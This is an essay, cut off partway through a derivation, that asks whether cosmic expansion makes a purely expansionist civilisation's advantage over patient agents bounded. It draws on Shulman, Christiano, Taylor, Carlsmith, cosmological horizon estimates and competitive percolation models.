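# Does a Bounded Universe Make the Advantage of Pure Expansion Temporary?

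## What is the argument, and what would "temporary" mean?

Writers on the far future have long worried that, once civilisations can cross interstellar space, those that care only about spreading will crowd out those that care about anything else. They usually reason by analogy with evolution, where whatever multiplies fastest tends to end up everywhere. In 2012 Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, argued that this worry is largely mistaken in our actual universe.

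Shulman imagined two advanced civilisations that start expanding from neighbouring places at about the same time, with nobody else around. The Eudaimonians want to use star systems to create large numbers of people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts want to expand their territory as fast as possible, and they produce much less welfare, or negative welfare. The outcome depends on how large the Locusts' advantage is. If they take nearly everything, little could be done to save the rest, but an even split with nothing wasted would be half as good as a universe wholly owned by the Eudaimonians.

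Shulman's answer was that the edge is close to nil. The Eudaimonians can travel at nearly top speed, just as the Locusts do, until they arrive at the most distant galaxies open to them, and only then start making happy lives. The one extra thing their probes must carry is an instruction about what to do at the end, which by his estimate would slow them by a negligible amount. (The instruction could even be to wait for orders travelling behind.)

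The argument depends on the supply of reachable resources being finite. If resources extended forever in every direction, even the smallest speed penalty would eventually be ruinous, because the faster civilisation would pull ahead, close around the slower one and claim practically everything beyond. The slower one might hold a region billions of light-years across, but its share of the total would shrink towards zero. However, space is expanding, and galaxies recede faster the farther away they are, so a traveller leaving now could reach only some of them, however long the journey. The matter in those galaxies makes up the reachable universe.

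A pure expander (several writers call it a "locust") is an agent that values only spreading and gaining resources. A patient agent has any other goal, good or bad, and is willing to gather resources before pursuing it. The growth phase lasts as long as someone can still reach unclaimed resources, and the frontier is the moving edge between claimed and unclaimed resources. Conversion means turning gathered resources into whatever the agent values. Shulman proposes that a patient agent should expand as fast as it can during the growth phase and convert afterwards.

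### The premises

Spelled out, the argument needs six things to be true:

1. The resources that anyone can reach are finite.
2. A patient agent can expand almost as fast as a pure expander.
3. The race leaves most resources unburned. (Burning means using resources up for speed, numbers or arms, so that they cannot serve any later purpose.)
4. A patient agent can convert what is left at a modest loss.
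5. Whoever holds resources when growth stops can keep them.
6. The plan to convert survives until the time comes to carry it out.

Finite resources and nearly equal speed are enough to limit how far ahead the pure expander can get by the end of the growth phase. The other premises concern whether the patient agent's holdings are worth anything to it in the end. Someone could accept the limit and still expect a dismal future, for instance because both sides burned most of what they reached. Anders Sandberg's *Space races* (2018) considers whether even very aggressive expanders would leave significant resources for consumption.

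*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) gave reasons to doubt the last two premises before Shulman wrote. Bostrom doubted that agents who value conscious and enjoyable lives could simply invest now and consume later, as people do in a market. More productive competitors might rob them, openly or by bending the law in their own favour. Their values might also drift over the eons, and even occasional defections to the other side would have to be offset by an equal flow back. Bostrom also worried that a flourishing population is something many people want but no individual has a reason to provide. This problem does not arise in Shulman's case, where each civilisation acts as a single agent, but it would if the patient side consisted of many parties who each hoped that the others would do the converting.

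A more recent essay, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), challenges the premise about speed. Its example is a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. The machine has to keep its idea of a paperclip intact as its understanding of physics changes, and it has to reject changes to itself that would make it more competitive but less devoted to paperclips. A rival that values intelligence and capability for their own sake doesn't have to do either, so it should win under ruthless selection.

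Having a separate final goal does seem to put an agent at a disadvantage. But whether this matters depends on how large the disadvantage is and how long selection has to act on it, and the essay gives no figure for either. The essay concedes that an agent with a fixed goal might win early and then shut everyone else out, but replies that even a sole ruler must keep repairing itself, policing its descendants and watching for threats. This reply casts more doubt on whether such an agent could keep its position than on whether it could win early.

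### Three meanings of "advantage"

When people call the pure expander's advantage temporary, the advantage they mean may be faster growth, a share that rises each year, or a larger final share. An agent can have one of these without another. Suppose the pure expander holds 60 galaxies and the patient agent holds 40, and over the next period they add 6 and 5. The pure expander has grown faster, counted in galaxies, but its share has fallen from 60% to about 59.5%, because 5 is a larger fraction of 40 than 6 is of 60.

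What moves the shares is the gap between the two proportional growth rates. Write A and B for the holdings of the pure expander and the patient agent, and g_A and g_B for the rates at which those holdings grow in proportion to their size. If growth stops at time T, then

A(T) / B(T) = A(0) / B(0) × exp( ∫₀ᵀ (g_A − g_B) dt ).

Suppose the two start level and the pure expander's growth rate is higher by a tenth of a percent per period. It holds about 52.5% of the total after 100 periods and more than 99.99% after 10,000. A constant gap is a simplification, since real expansion through space need not behave like compound interest. Any lasting gap in these rates is decisive if the race never ends, but if it stops, the final advantage depends on both the size of the gap and how long the race lasted.

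The pure expander's faster growth and its gains in share are temporary, because both end once nobody can reach anything unclaimed. Its larger final share lasts unless somebody starts taking resources from somebody else. If it holds 52.5% when the last reachable galaxy is claimed, it still holds 52.5% a trillion years later. "Bounded" therefore describes the advantage more exactly than "temporary". A bounded advantage can still be large. If the race in the example stopped after 10,000 periods, the outcome would be bounded, but the patient agent would have almost nothing.

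Bostrom drew a related distinction between two ways of being outcompeted. A kind of agent may lose what it holds and die out, as usually happens in nature, or it may keep everything it has, perhaps forever, while its share of the world's wealth steadily declines. He considered the second a disaster too, because the competitors would be taking resources that could have served better purposes. An end to growth limits how far a share can fall in this second way. It does not protect against dispossession, which could begin at any time and might well begin once the only resources left to take belong to other agents.

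### An accounting of what the patient agent gets

It helps to put the whole argument into one product:

value realised = share obtained × fraction not burned × fraction kept from rivals × conversion efficiency × chance that the plan survives

The product measures value by the patient agent's own standards, and 1 stands for the entire reachable universe, unburned and perfectly converted. Each fraction applies to what remains after the earlier ones. Shulman's even split without waste gives 0.5, since every factor except the share is 1. The product assumes that twice the resources are worth twice as much. An agent that would be content with one galaxy has much less to fear from a pure expander, provided it can keep that galaxy.

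Suppose, using invented numbers, that a patient agent obtains a share of 0.49, uses up a fifth of it, loses a tenth of the remainder to rivals, converts what is left at 90% efficiency, and has a 70% chance of sticking to its plan. The expected value is about 0.222. Matching the pure expander's share of 0.50 would raise it to 0.227, while raising the chance of sticking to the plan to 80% instead would raise it to 0.254. With these numbers, at least, the share lost in the race is one of the smaller losses.

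The share an agent obtains and the fraction it keeps from rivals decide who wins, meaning who ends up holding the resources. Burning and conversion efficiency decide only how much the holder enjoys. (An agent that refuses to burn may end up with a smaller share, so it cannot simply maximise both its share and what it leaves unburned. That loss is already counted in the share.) The survival of the plan also helps decide who wins, because if a patient agent's heirs come to value spreading for its own sake, pure expansion has won even if no rival captured a single star.

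By its own standards, the pure expander has much less to account for. It has nothing to convert, and the resources it uses to spread are not a loss.

### From Hanson to Carlsmith

The debate starts with *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998), in which the economist Robin Hanson modelled settlers who hop from star to star, with each new place going to whoever lands first. He assumed that the process had gone on long enough for selection to leave the front to those who travel at the highest average speed anyone can sustain. He also left out the overall evolution of the universe, which is reasonable in a first model. Shulman added it, which limits how long selection at the frontier can continue.

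Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), gave the idea a more general form. In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) argued that anyone who cares about the future has reason to survive and gather resources, whatever they want them for. Selection among agents who plan ahead should therefore favour patient agents, whatever their goals. History has not looked like this, Christiano argued, because animals do not reason backwards from distant goals and human parents and institutions cannot pass on their values intact, but machines might be able to do both.

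Much of the later discussion depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which comes from Christiano (2019), *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The general assumption is that any way of gaining influence open to one agent has an equally effective counterpart for agents with other goals. If AI systems with alien goals control 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%, Christiano wanted to be able to say that humans can expect about 99% of the influence over the long-run future. He meant flexible influence, which its holders can decide how to use later. He borrowed the name from game theory, where a player can sometimes show that an opponent has no guaranteed win because the player could use the same strategy first. Christiano did not think the assumption strictly true, and listed eleven ways it might fail, but he thought it close enough to the truth to reason from.

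A small theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* underlies the argument. Taylor considered games in which the players' shares always add up to one and no player has a privileged position. If a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k greater than 1, and knows the policy of the players outside it, it can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k. To do this, the coalition divides into k − 1 groups, each the size of the opposition, and every group adopts the opposition's policy. By symmetry, each group expects as much as the opposition does, so the opposition can expect no more than 1/k. Setting k = 100 gives Christiano's 99%, and setting k = 2 gives something like Shulman's two civilisations, where a patient agent that starts level with its rival and copies it can expect half.

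The theorem guarantees nothing to a patient side that starts with less than half, and Taylor also constructed games in which any majority can take almost everything. The condition that shares add up to one also leaves out the burning of resources. A patient agent that copies a wasteful rival move for move gets an equal share of a smaller total. The theorem therefore supports a claim about the share obtained, and the other factors in the product need separate arguments. Taylor also noted that copying is difficult in practice. What an agent should do to gain resources depends on where it is, so it has to translate its rival's policy into its own circumstances, and it is not obvious how to do that.

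The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed burning resources for speed in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* He first compared a utilitarian with an agent that wants paperclips. Strategy-stealing seems to work in this case, because the two can behave identically until the end, when one makes happiness and the other makes paperclips. He then considered an agent that wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. The utilitarian could copy this, but both it and the paperclip-maker would hardly want to.

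Carlsmith listed several other ways a goal might handicap its holder, but the distinction he drew here matters most for the race. Sometimes everyone in a race would rather slow down but lacks a way to trust the others. Two patient agents are in that position, and a binding agreement would leave both better off. A patient agent can't make such a deal with a pure expander, because the pure expander likes the burning that the patient agent wants to stop. Unless the patient agent can restrain the pure expander by force, it has to match the burning or give up some of its share.

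## What brings growth to an end?

A patient agent has to keep pace with a pure expander only while unclaimed resources remain within reach. We can expect that period to end because of the way space expands.

Cosmologists track the expansion with the scale factor, a(t), the size of space at time t relative to its size today. It equals 1 now, and when it reaches 2, distant galaxies will be twice as far apart as they are today. Gravity keeps planets, galaxies and clusters of galaxies from stretching with space. Comoving distance is ordinary distance divided by a(t), so the comoving distance between distant galaxies stays nearly constant as the universe expands.

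Suppose someone fires a beam of light into the sky tonight. It passes through a light-year of space every year, but the grid keeps stretching, so each year the beam covers less of it. The comoving distance it will ever cover is

D = ∫ c dt / a(t), taken from now to the infinite future,

where c is the speed of light. If the universe contained only matter, gravity would slow the expansion, a(t) would grow as t^(2/3), and D would be infinite. The beam would get to every galaxy eventually.

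The expansion is speeding up. Cosmologists attribute this to dark energy, an unexplained form of energy that fills empty space. Their standard model treats its density as constant, so a(t) approaches exponential growth, with lengths doubling about every 12 billion years. In each doubling period the beam covers half as much of the grid as in the one before. Just as the sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never gets past 2, the beam never gets past a certain comoving distance, called the horizon. Since nothing can outrun the beam, nothing that sets out with it can get past the horizon either.

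In *Space races*, Sandberg puts the horizon at 15.4 billion light-years (4.71 billion parsecs). In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord puts it slightly farther away, at 16.5 billion light-years. The gap seems to come mostly from different input measurements. Sandberg's earlier paper with Stuart Armstrong, *Eternity in six hours* (2013), assumed a faster present expansion and more dark energy than Ord did.

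Ord calculates that light emitted at the Big Bang can travel at most 62.9 billion light-years, measured on a grid that expands with space, and that it has already travelled 46.4 billion. Anyone leaving now could cover at most the remaining 16.5 billion, about a quarter of the total. Fewer than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can see are still within reach.

### Speed and refuelling

A traveller moving at a constant fraction of light speed can cover that same fraction of the distance to the horizon. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a traveller at a tenth of light speed can reach only a thousandth of the matter within the horizon.

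Keeping up a fixed speed is hard, though, because a coasting probe slows relative to its surroundings as it reaches regions whose galaxies are receding from its starting point. Armstrong calculates in *Space races* that a probe launched once at half light speed travels 1.24 billion parsecs. If it stops every billion years to gather fuel and get back up to speed, it travels 2.31 billion parsecs. Continual re-acceleration would increase that only to 2.36 billion.

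The table combines the single-launch figures from Armstrong and Sandberg with the share of the reachable universe that each strategy gives access to. Each share is the strategy's distance divided by Sandberg's horizon, then cubed.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Reach from one launch (billion parsecs) | Galaxies reached from one launch | Share of the reachable universe, one launch | Share with continual re-acceleration |
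|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.24 | 116 million | 2% | 13% |
| 80% | 2.33 | 762 million | 12% | 51% |
| 99% | 4.09 | 4.13 billion | 65% | 97% |

(The galaxy counts are low because they include only bright galaxies. Ord, using a newer estimate of how densely galaxies fill space, puts about 20 billion within the horizon.)

Refuelling helps slow probes most. At half light speed it multiplies the accessible volume nearly sevenfold, but at 99% it increases it by only about half, because a probe that starts with so much momentum takes much longer to slow down. Going from 80% to 99% of light speed on a single launch multiplies the number of galaxies within reach by more than five, so the energy needed for speed matters a great deal to a patient agent who wants resources.

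These figures also limit how many rounds of settlement there could be. Hanson's settlers hopped from star to star, and selection had a chance to act at every hop. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilisation could instead aim probes directly at every galaxy it can reach, and get to every star in two or three stages. Stopping every billion years would raise that to dozens, still far fewer than crossing billions of light-years one star at a time would take.

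### How the growth phase winds down

The reachable universe is already shrinking. Its radius falls by about one light-year a year, and Ord estimates that this puts roughly three galaxies out of reach each year, which is only about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. A civilisation that waited a million years before setting out would lose 0.02% of what it could have reached. The loss would be about 2% after 100 million years, about 20% after a billion, and about 80% after 10 billion. These percentages are much the same for a traveller at a tenth of light speed as for one at nearly light speed.

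Growth would taper off gradually. A civilisation that left now and travelled at light speed would reach half of the available galaxies within 30 billion years, 90% within 60 billion and 99% within 100 billion. In principle there would always be a few more galaxies to reach after that, but they would add less than 1% to the total. Many stars would still be shining then, since the smallest burn for trillions of years.

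Even before the horizon starts to matter, growth through space has to slow down. A population with plenty of room can double at regular intervals, because every member can produce more members. A civilisation that has filled a ball of space can expand only at the surface, and the surface moves no faster than its ships. If v is their speed, the comoving volume it has reached by time t is at most

V(t) = (4π/3) × [ ∫ v dt′ / a(t′) ]³, taken from the start of the expansion to t.

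While a(t) has barely changed, this is the volume of a ball of radius vt, so it grows with the cube of time. A ball's volume doubles when its radius grows by 26%. At light speed, that takes 260,000 years for a ball with a radius of a million light-years, and 260 million years for one with a radius of a billion.

Exponential growth would run into this limit early. Starting from one star, a civilisation that doubled its holdings every thousand years would need only 38 doublings to fill a galaxy of 250 billion stars. That would take 38,000 years, but the far side of the Milky Way is roughly 75,000 light-years from Earth. A steady compound lead that lasts for thousands of doublings is therefore impossible, however eager the leader is. (The limit applies to the amount of matter an agent holds. It might go on finding better uses for that matter.)

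Once the expansion of space becomes important, the integral in the formula levels off and growth becomes slower than cubic. Most of the matter is also far away, since half of the volume inside the horizon lies in the outermost fifth of the distance, and every traveller reaches that region late.

### When groups of galaxies lose contact

The expansion of space carries groups of galaxies away from each other, but it cannot pull apart a group that gravity holds together. The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group, which has about 55 galaxies. Ord calculates that in roughly 150 billion years even light will no longer be able to cross from the Local Group to its nearest neighbours. He cites two earlier estimates of 100 billion and 175 billion years. Slower travellers would have to leave sooner, within about 80 billion years at 2% of light speed.

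Each group then has only its own matter to use. Unless someone had moved matter together beforehand, the largest single holdings would be clusters such as Virgo, which has around a thousand galaxies. Separation would also prevent armies from one group from reaching another.

Contact with distant settlements ends long before the groups around a civilisation's birthplace drift apart. On Ord's figures, anyone who travels more than about 8.2 billion light-years, halfway to the horizon, can never return or get a message home. A civilisation that spreads as far as it can will therefore have outposts it can never hear from.

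### Neighbours could stop growth sooner

The limit described so far applies if there are no other civilisations. If others are also expanding, the unclaimed space between them runs out when their borders meet.

In *Space races*, Sandberg estimates that if λ expanding civilisations per unit of volume are scattered at random, each one's nearest neighbour is typically about 0.55 × λ^(−1/3) away. With an average of one civilisation in every cube a billion light-years on a side, that distance is 550 million light-years. If civilisations were a thousand times rarer, it would be only ten times greater. The typical neighbour would lie beyond the horizon only if the reachable universe contained, on average, fewer than about 0.7 expanding civilisations.

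Ord points out that two civilisations can compete for the places between them even if neither could ever reach the other's home. Civilisations starting today can compete in this way from up to 33 billion light-years apart, twice the distance to the horizon. For a civilisation to avoid such competition, a region eight times the volume of the reachable universe would therefore have to be empty of others. A civilisation that started earlier could compete from even farther away.

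The physicist S. Jay Olson worked out how a whole universe would fill up. Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, treats each civilisation as a bubble that appears at a random place and grows at a fixed speed, much as bubbles form and spread in boiling water. If all the bubbles grow at the same speed and claim space on arrival, the fraction of space still unclaimed at time t is

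g(t) = exp( −∫₀ᵗ f(t′) V(t′, t) dt′ ),

where f(t′) is the rate at which expanding civilisations appear per unit of volume and V(t′, t) is the volume that one born at t′ has reached by t. (Olson modifies the formula for cases with several speeds. The simple version also counts imaginary bubbles that start inside space already claimed. A fast one could break out of a slow real bubble, and the formula would then overstate how much space the fast civilisations take.) *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, a 2026 paper, uses a stripped-down version of the same model for individual galaxies.

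If we hold f constant and ignore the stretching of space, the exponent becomes −(π/3) f v³ t⁴. Olson's lowest rate is one new civilisation per 100 cubic billion light-years per billion years. At that rate, civilisations expanding at nearly light speed would take half of space a little under 3 billion years after the first ones could appear. His highest rate is 100,000 times greater, but it shortens that time only to about 160 million years, because time enters to the fourth power.

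At either rate, borders would meet long before the horizon mattered. But Olson chose this range to give convenient timescales, so it is not evidence of how common such civilisations are. Humans also live in a region that nobody has visibly claimed, which *Space races* notes is evidence against high rates, at least for fast expanders.

Hanson has turned the same observation into an argument that such neighbours exist. In *If loud aliens explain human earliness, quiet aliens are also rare* (2021), he and three co-authors start from how surprisingly early humans seem to have appeared in the history of the universe. They propose that expanding civilisations, which Hanson calls "grabby", eventually fill space and prevent new civilisations from arising there, so one like ours has to appear before that happens. On this view, a civilisation's growth will end when it reaches space that another already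 occupies. The argument relies heavily on the date at which one species appeared, so I would be wary of basing much else on it.

A pure expander stops growing sooner if another civilization's border is nearby. It then has a neighbor that might threaten its territory, though Sandberg assumes that claimed resources are safe and Olson assumes that nobody retakes territory.

### Will the acceleration last?

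The horizon exists because of how the universe will expand over the entire future. The possible futures can be sorted by w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. If w stays constant above −1 and dark energy dominates, the scale factor grows as t^p, with p = 2 / (3(1 + w)). The integral for D is finite when p is greater than 1, which requires w to be below −1/3. In the standard model, w = −1 and the scale factor grows exponentially instead.

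In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) team, which maps millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, reported signs that dark energy is getting weaker. The universe's expansion was still accelerating, but the acceleration seemed to be weakening. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes the Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou, who says the team puts the odds of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, or a little over four standard deviations (σ). Efstathiou says his own confidence that the team's interpretation is wrong is higher than that.

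Newer work from DESI has made the case weaker. Forero-Sánchez, Novell-Masot and colleagues (2026), in *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO*, added information about how galaxies cluster in threes. They then compared constant dark energy with a model in which w changes over time:

- DESI data alone agreed with constant dark energy to within 1σ.
- Adding the cosmic microwave background, the faint afterglow of the Big Bang, produced a 2.8σ preference for change.
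- Adding a recently reanalysed set of supernovae instead gave 1.6σ.
- All three together gave 3.1σ.

A 3.1σ result would turn up by chance about once in 500 tries, if the errors are well understood. Physicists usually require 5σ before calling something a discovery. The preference also came mostly from the microwave background, and the new clustering information consistently reduced it. DESI expects to release its next large dataset in spring 2027.

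Supernovae have also provided hints that dark energy may be changing. Lea (2026) reports in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* that a new catalogue adds to the evidence. Bayushkina (2026) says in *Scientists Tested the Main Theory of Dark Energy* (in Russian) that the signs are weak, and that the data from 2,884 supernovae fit a changing dark energy only slightly better than a constant one.

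In a more radical challenge, a 2025 reanalysis by a team at Yonsei University in Seoul suggested that the universe's expansion is not accelerating at all. Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) rejects that conclusion, and Lea's *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026) also reports that the acceleration has survived scrutiny.

None of this shows that the horizon will disappear. Dark energy could weaken considerably and still leave w below −1/3, so the expansion would keep accelerating and only a finite number of galaxies would be reachable. The horizon would disappear only if dark energy faded enough to end the acceleration permanently. Observations of the past cannot rule that out. Even if the fading began 150 billion years from now, it would in principle make other groups reachable again, although they would by then be nearly 3,000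 times farther apart than today.

A universe without a horizon would weaken the argument that the pure expander's lead is bounded, though perhaps less than it seems. Ord gives two reasons to expect finite resources anyway. Most matter may eventually decay, leaving late travellers only scattered particles that take more energy to collect than they yield. And in a large enough universe, any expanding civilisation would eventually run into others on every side, as long as the chance of one arising on a given planet is above zero. Neighbours would then set the limit, but they might be so far away that the race could last vastly longer than 100 billion years, and a small advantage in speed would keep growing throughout that time.

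Other futures would also keep the race finite but leave less time afterwards. If w stayed below −1, the scale factor would become infinite in a finite time. Before then, the expansion would tear apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms, which cosmologists call the Big Rip. If dark energy instead faded and gravity reversed the expansion, the universe would collapse in a Big Crunch, which Schilling describes as a remote possibility. Both would hurt a patient agent much more than a pure expander, because the patient agent needs time to use what it has gathered.

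## How much does a slightly slower agent lose?

Cosmic expansion limits how long the race can last, but a slow agent could still fall a long way behind over 15.4 billion light-years. Shulman tried to estimate how far behind it would fall.

He pictured probes that fly to a star or galaxy, build more probes from the material there and send those onward. Such a probe needs software to run the whole enterprise, maps of the sky and a large library of engineering knowledge, which might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). An instruction to start making happy lives at the end might add a billionth to that data, and the rest of the probe could be far heavier than its data storage. Shulman therefore guessed that the instruction might slow the probe by only a trillionth. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year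 behind, or less than four days at nearly light speed.

The loss would be small even if this estimate were too low. If two ships get the same launch energy and one is heavier by a small fraction m, the heavier one is slower by the fraction m / (γ(γ + 1)). Here γ is the Lorentz factor, which is 1 at rest, about 7 at 99% of light speed, and higher still closer to light speed. Suppose the instruction added a billionth to the mass of the whole ship, not just to the mass of its data. At 99% of light speed, the ship would be only about a quarter of a light-year behind at the horizon.

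In an endless universe, expanding even a trillionth more slowly than a rival would eventually be too great a disadvantage. In Shulman's example, two civilisations start 10 light-years apart, and the slower one's disadvantage is negligible after 10 billion light-years but overwhelming after a trillion trillion. In our universe, competition to expand ends long before either civilisation gets that far.

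### A rival ten light-years away

One obvious way to judge whether a lag is small is to compare it with the distance between the two starting points, since each agent has a head start towards the places nearer to it. Shulman did not work out how the lag and the distance combine, but the geometry is simple.

Suppose the agents leave at the same moment from points a distance D apart, and each place goes to whoever gets there first. Let k be the slower agent's speed divided by the faster one's. The slower agent wins a place if

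distance from the slower agent's start < k × distance from the faster agent's start.

If k = 1, the border is a flat plane halfway between them, and each gets half of space. If k is any smaller, the border curves round the slower agent and closes into a sphere of radius

R = kD / (1 − k²).

The expansion of space does not spoil this. As long as both agents keep up their speeds, it slows their progress in comoving distance by the same proportion, so k doesn't change. (If they coast without refuelling, a small gap between two fast ships widens, by up to fiftyfold if they set out at 99% of light speed.)

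With D = 10 light-years and a penalty of one in a trillion, R is 5 trillion light-years. In an endless universe, the slower agent would never get anything beyond that. But neither agent can reach past the horizon, 15.4 billion light-years away, and the border has hardly begun to curve at that distance, so the slower agent gets almost half of the reachable space.

We can turn this into a general rule. Let L be how far behind the slower agent is when the faster one gets to the horizon, in comoving light-years. If the speed penalty is small and the agents start close together compared with the distance to the horizon, the slower agent's share of the reachable universe is

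1/2 − (3/8) × L/D, if L is at most D,

(1/8) × (D/L)³, if L is at least D.

For two agents that start 10 light-years apart, this gives:

| Speed penalty | Lag at the horizon (light-years) | Slower agent's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 0.015 | 49.9% |
| 3.25 in ten billion | 5 | 31.25%, or 5/16 |
| 1 in a billion | 15.4 | 3.4% |
| 1 in a million | 15,400 | 3.4 parts in 100 billion |

In the last row, the slower agent's whole territory is a sphere with a radius of 5 million light-years, which might hold a small group of galaxies. The horizon does not reduce the slower agent's loss, because the faster agent encloses the sphere long before reaching the horizon.

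The bound therefore protects a slower agent only if its total lag is small compared with the initial separation. The lag from Shulman's penalty is easily small enough, but the lag from the 1% boost that Carlsmith imagined getting by burning a galaxy is not. If a pure expander stayed 1% faster than a neighbour 10 light-years away, the neighbour would end up with a sphere about 500 light-years in radius, a small part of one galaxy.

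If an agent had no rivals, travelling 1% slower would reduce the volume it could reach by only about 3%, because volume is proportional to the cube of distance. Nearly all the harm from being slightly slow comes from rivals getting there first.

A slower civilisation loses much less if it starts far from its rival. If two civilisations arise a billion light-years apart and one is 1% slower, the slower one still gets more than 40% of the reachable universe. Factions of a single civilisation might start on neighbouring planets only ten light-minutes apart. In that case, being slower by even Shulman's one trillionth leaves a faction with about 2 parts in 10 billion. This is a problem for his argument, because a split within one civilisation is among the likelier ways for such a race to begin. But Shulman was also optimistic because he thought nobody's arrival times would be so exact.

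### Luck in arrival times

Stars are unevenly spaced, and meteorites and supernovae damage some probes but not others. Shulman expected these differences to matter far more than a lag of a few days.

Suppose each side's arrival time at a given place varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1,000 years, following a bell curve, and that the two sides' luck is independent. The gap between their arrival times then has a standard deviation of about 1,414 years, and the slower agent gets there first with probability

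Φ(−lag / 1,414),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If its average lag is 5 years, it wins about 49.9% of such places. With a lag of 1,000 years it wins 24%, and with 10,000 years fewer than one in a trillion.

This saves a slower agent from many of the defeats in the table. If the spread is the same everywhere, measured in the same comoving terms as the lag, a penalty of one in a billion leaves it with 49.7% of the reachable universe instead of 3.4%. It matters little whether the two agents started ten light-years or ten light-minutes apart. But luck can't fully offset larger penalties. A penalty of one in ten million leaves the slower agent with 21%, and one in a million leaves it with 0.06%.

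I doubt we can count on a spread of 1,000 years, because a determined racer can remove most of it by sending more ships. A ship already travelling at the highest possible speed can be late but not early, so suppose accidents delay each ship by an exponentially distributed time that averages 1,000 years. If each side sends one ship to every place, an agent with a 5-year lag wins 49.8% of the time. If each side sends 100, its least delayed ship is on average only 10 years late, and the slower agent wins 30% of the time. With 10,000 ships each, the slower agent wins almost nothing. An agent with Shulman's lag, which is less than six days even at the horizon, would still win 43% of the time in that case. So his estimate still roughly holds when both sides send many spare ships, but an agent with a lag of several years would lose almost everything to a rival that sent enough of them.

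### Random growth with and without an edge

Mathematicians have studied a closely related problem for decades. In first-passage percolation, something spreads across a grid from neighbour to neighbour, and each step takes a random amount of time. In the competitive version, two rivals spread from different starting points, and each permanently keeps the points it reaches first.

On an endless grid, the slower rival's prospects are poor. *Multi-Particle Diffusion Limited Aggregation* (2016) describes the expected outcome when both rivals start from finite areas, which is that one surrounds the other and confines it to a finite region. Olle Häggström and Robin Pemantle conjectured that both can spread forever only if their speeds are exactly equal. *The two-type Richardson model with unbounded initial configurations* (2007) gives the best result towards this. If one rival's speed is fixed,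 the probability that both spread forever is zero for all but at most countably many speeds of the other. This falls just short of a proof because nobody has ruled out exceptions at unequal speeds, and the survey *50 years of first passage percolation* (2015) still listed it as the best result. The survey also describes a theorem by Olivier Garet and Régine Marchand, from *First-passage competition with different speeds*, which shows that on a two-dimensional grid one rival must end up with practically all of the area, even if the other keeps growing.

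Luck doesn't make up for the slower rival's lag here, because random delays over many independent steps partly cancel. Over a million steps, the lag grows a millionfold, but the random spread grows at most about a thousandfold. A slower rival is therefore less likely to win by luck in a race of many short hops than in one where probes fly directly to distant galaxies in only a few stages.

*Competing first passage percolation on random regular graphs* (Antunović, Dekel and colleagues, 2011) reports a very different result for a finite grid whose opposite edges join up, so that it has no boundary. One rival spreads until it holds a fixed fraction of the points, which can be as much as 90%. A slower rival then starts from one random free point. With high probability, the slower rival still ends up with a share of the points that does not shrink towards zero as the grid gets larger.

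This is close to what Shulman needs, but the starting points matter. A program that picks a random point on a large grid usually lands far from the leader's border, at a distance comparable with the size of the grid. The equivalent in cosmology would be two civilisations that arise billions of light-years apart. If a rival starts right next to an agent, the theorem may guarantee that agent only a tiny share.

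Antunović and colleagues also show that a finite space does not by itself keep the slower rival's loss small. They studied the same contest on random networks, in which every point has the same number of links but the links can lead anywhere. Growth there is roughly exponential. If both rivals start from a few random points and one spreads twice as fast, the slower one gets a number of points proportional to the square root of the total. On a network of a trillion points, that is on the order of a million. The slower rival loses less in ordinary space because a territory there can grow only at its surface.

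### Starting late

An agent can also fall behind by setting out late. Suppose two agents travel at the same speed, close to that of light, and one leaves T years after the other. No place is more than D closer to the latecomer's home than to its rival's, where D is the distance between the two homes. If T is greater than D in light-years, the latecomer wins nothing, because its rival reaches every place first. The rival even arrives at the latecomer's home before the latecomer has launched any ships.

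With a shorter delay, the latecomer's share of distant places is

½ × (1 − T/D).

If two neighbours are 10 light-years apart, a delay of one year cuts the slower agent's share from 50% to 45%, five years cuts it to 25%, and ten years cuts it to zero. If the same agent had no rival, Ord's figures suggest it could spend millions of years thinking before it expanded and lose very little.

Random variation in arrival times also reduces the slower agent's disadvantage, at least for distant galaxies. A ten-year delay hardly matters when arrivals vary by a thousand years. But this variation gives little protection near home, where journeys are short and arrival times are much more predictable, and an agent that loses its home has nowhere to launch from.

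### When it pays to wait for a faster ship

Leaving first is not always best, because a later ship may overtake an earlier one. In *Space races*, Sandberg gives a simple rule. For a journey of distance s, it is worth waiting d years to raise the speed from v₁ to v₂ if

s/v₁ − s/v₂ > d.

Over a billion light-years, it is worth waiting a year to travel faster by a billionth of the speed of light. Over ten light-years, the same increase in speed would save about a third of a second.

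Under this rule, waiting to leave at a higher speed is better for long journeys. Suppose one group leaves at 95% of light speed, and a second leaves from the same place a million years later at 99%. The second overtakes the first about 23.5 million light-years out. The first group keeps what it claimed before being overtaken, less than four billionths of the reachable universe, and the second gets everything farther away.

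Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, worked out how long to wait if ships keep improving. Between an 1804 steam locomotive and the Voyager 1 spacecraft, the top speed of human vehicles doubled about every 15 years. If that continued, and a journey would take τ₀ years for a ship leaving today, someone who waited t years would arrive after a total of

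t + τ₀ × 2^(−t/15) years.

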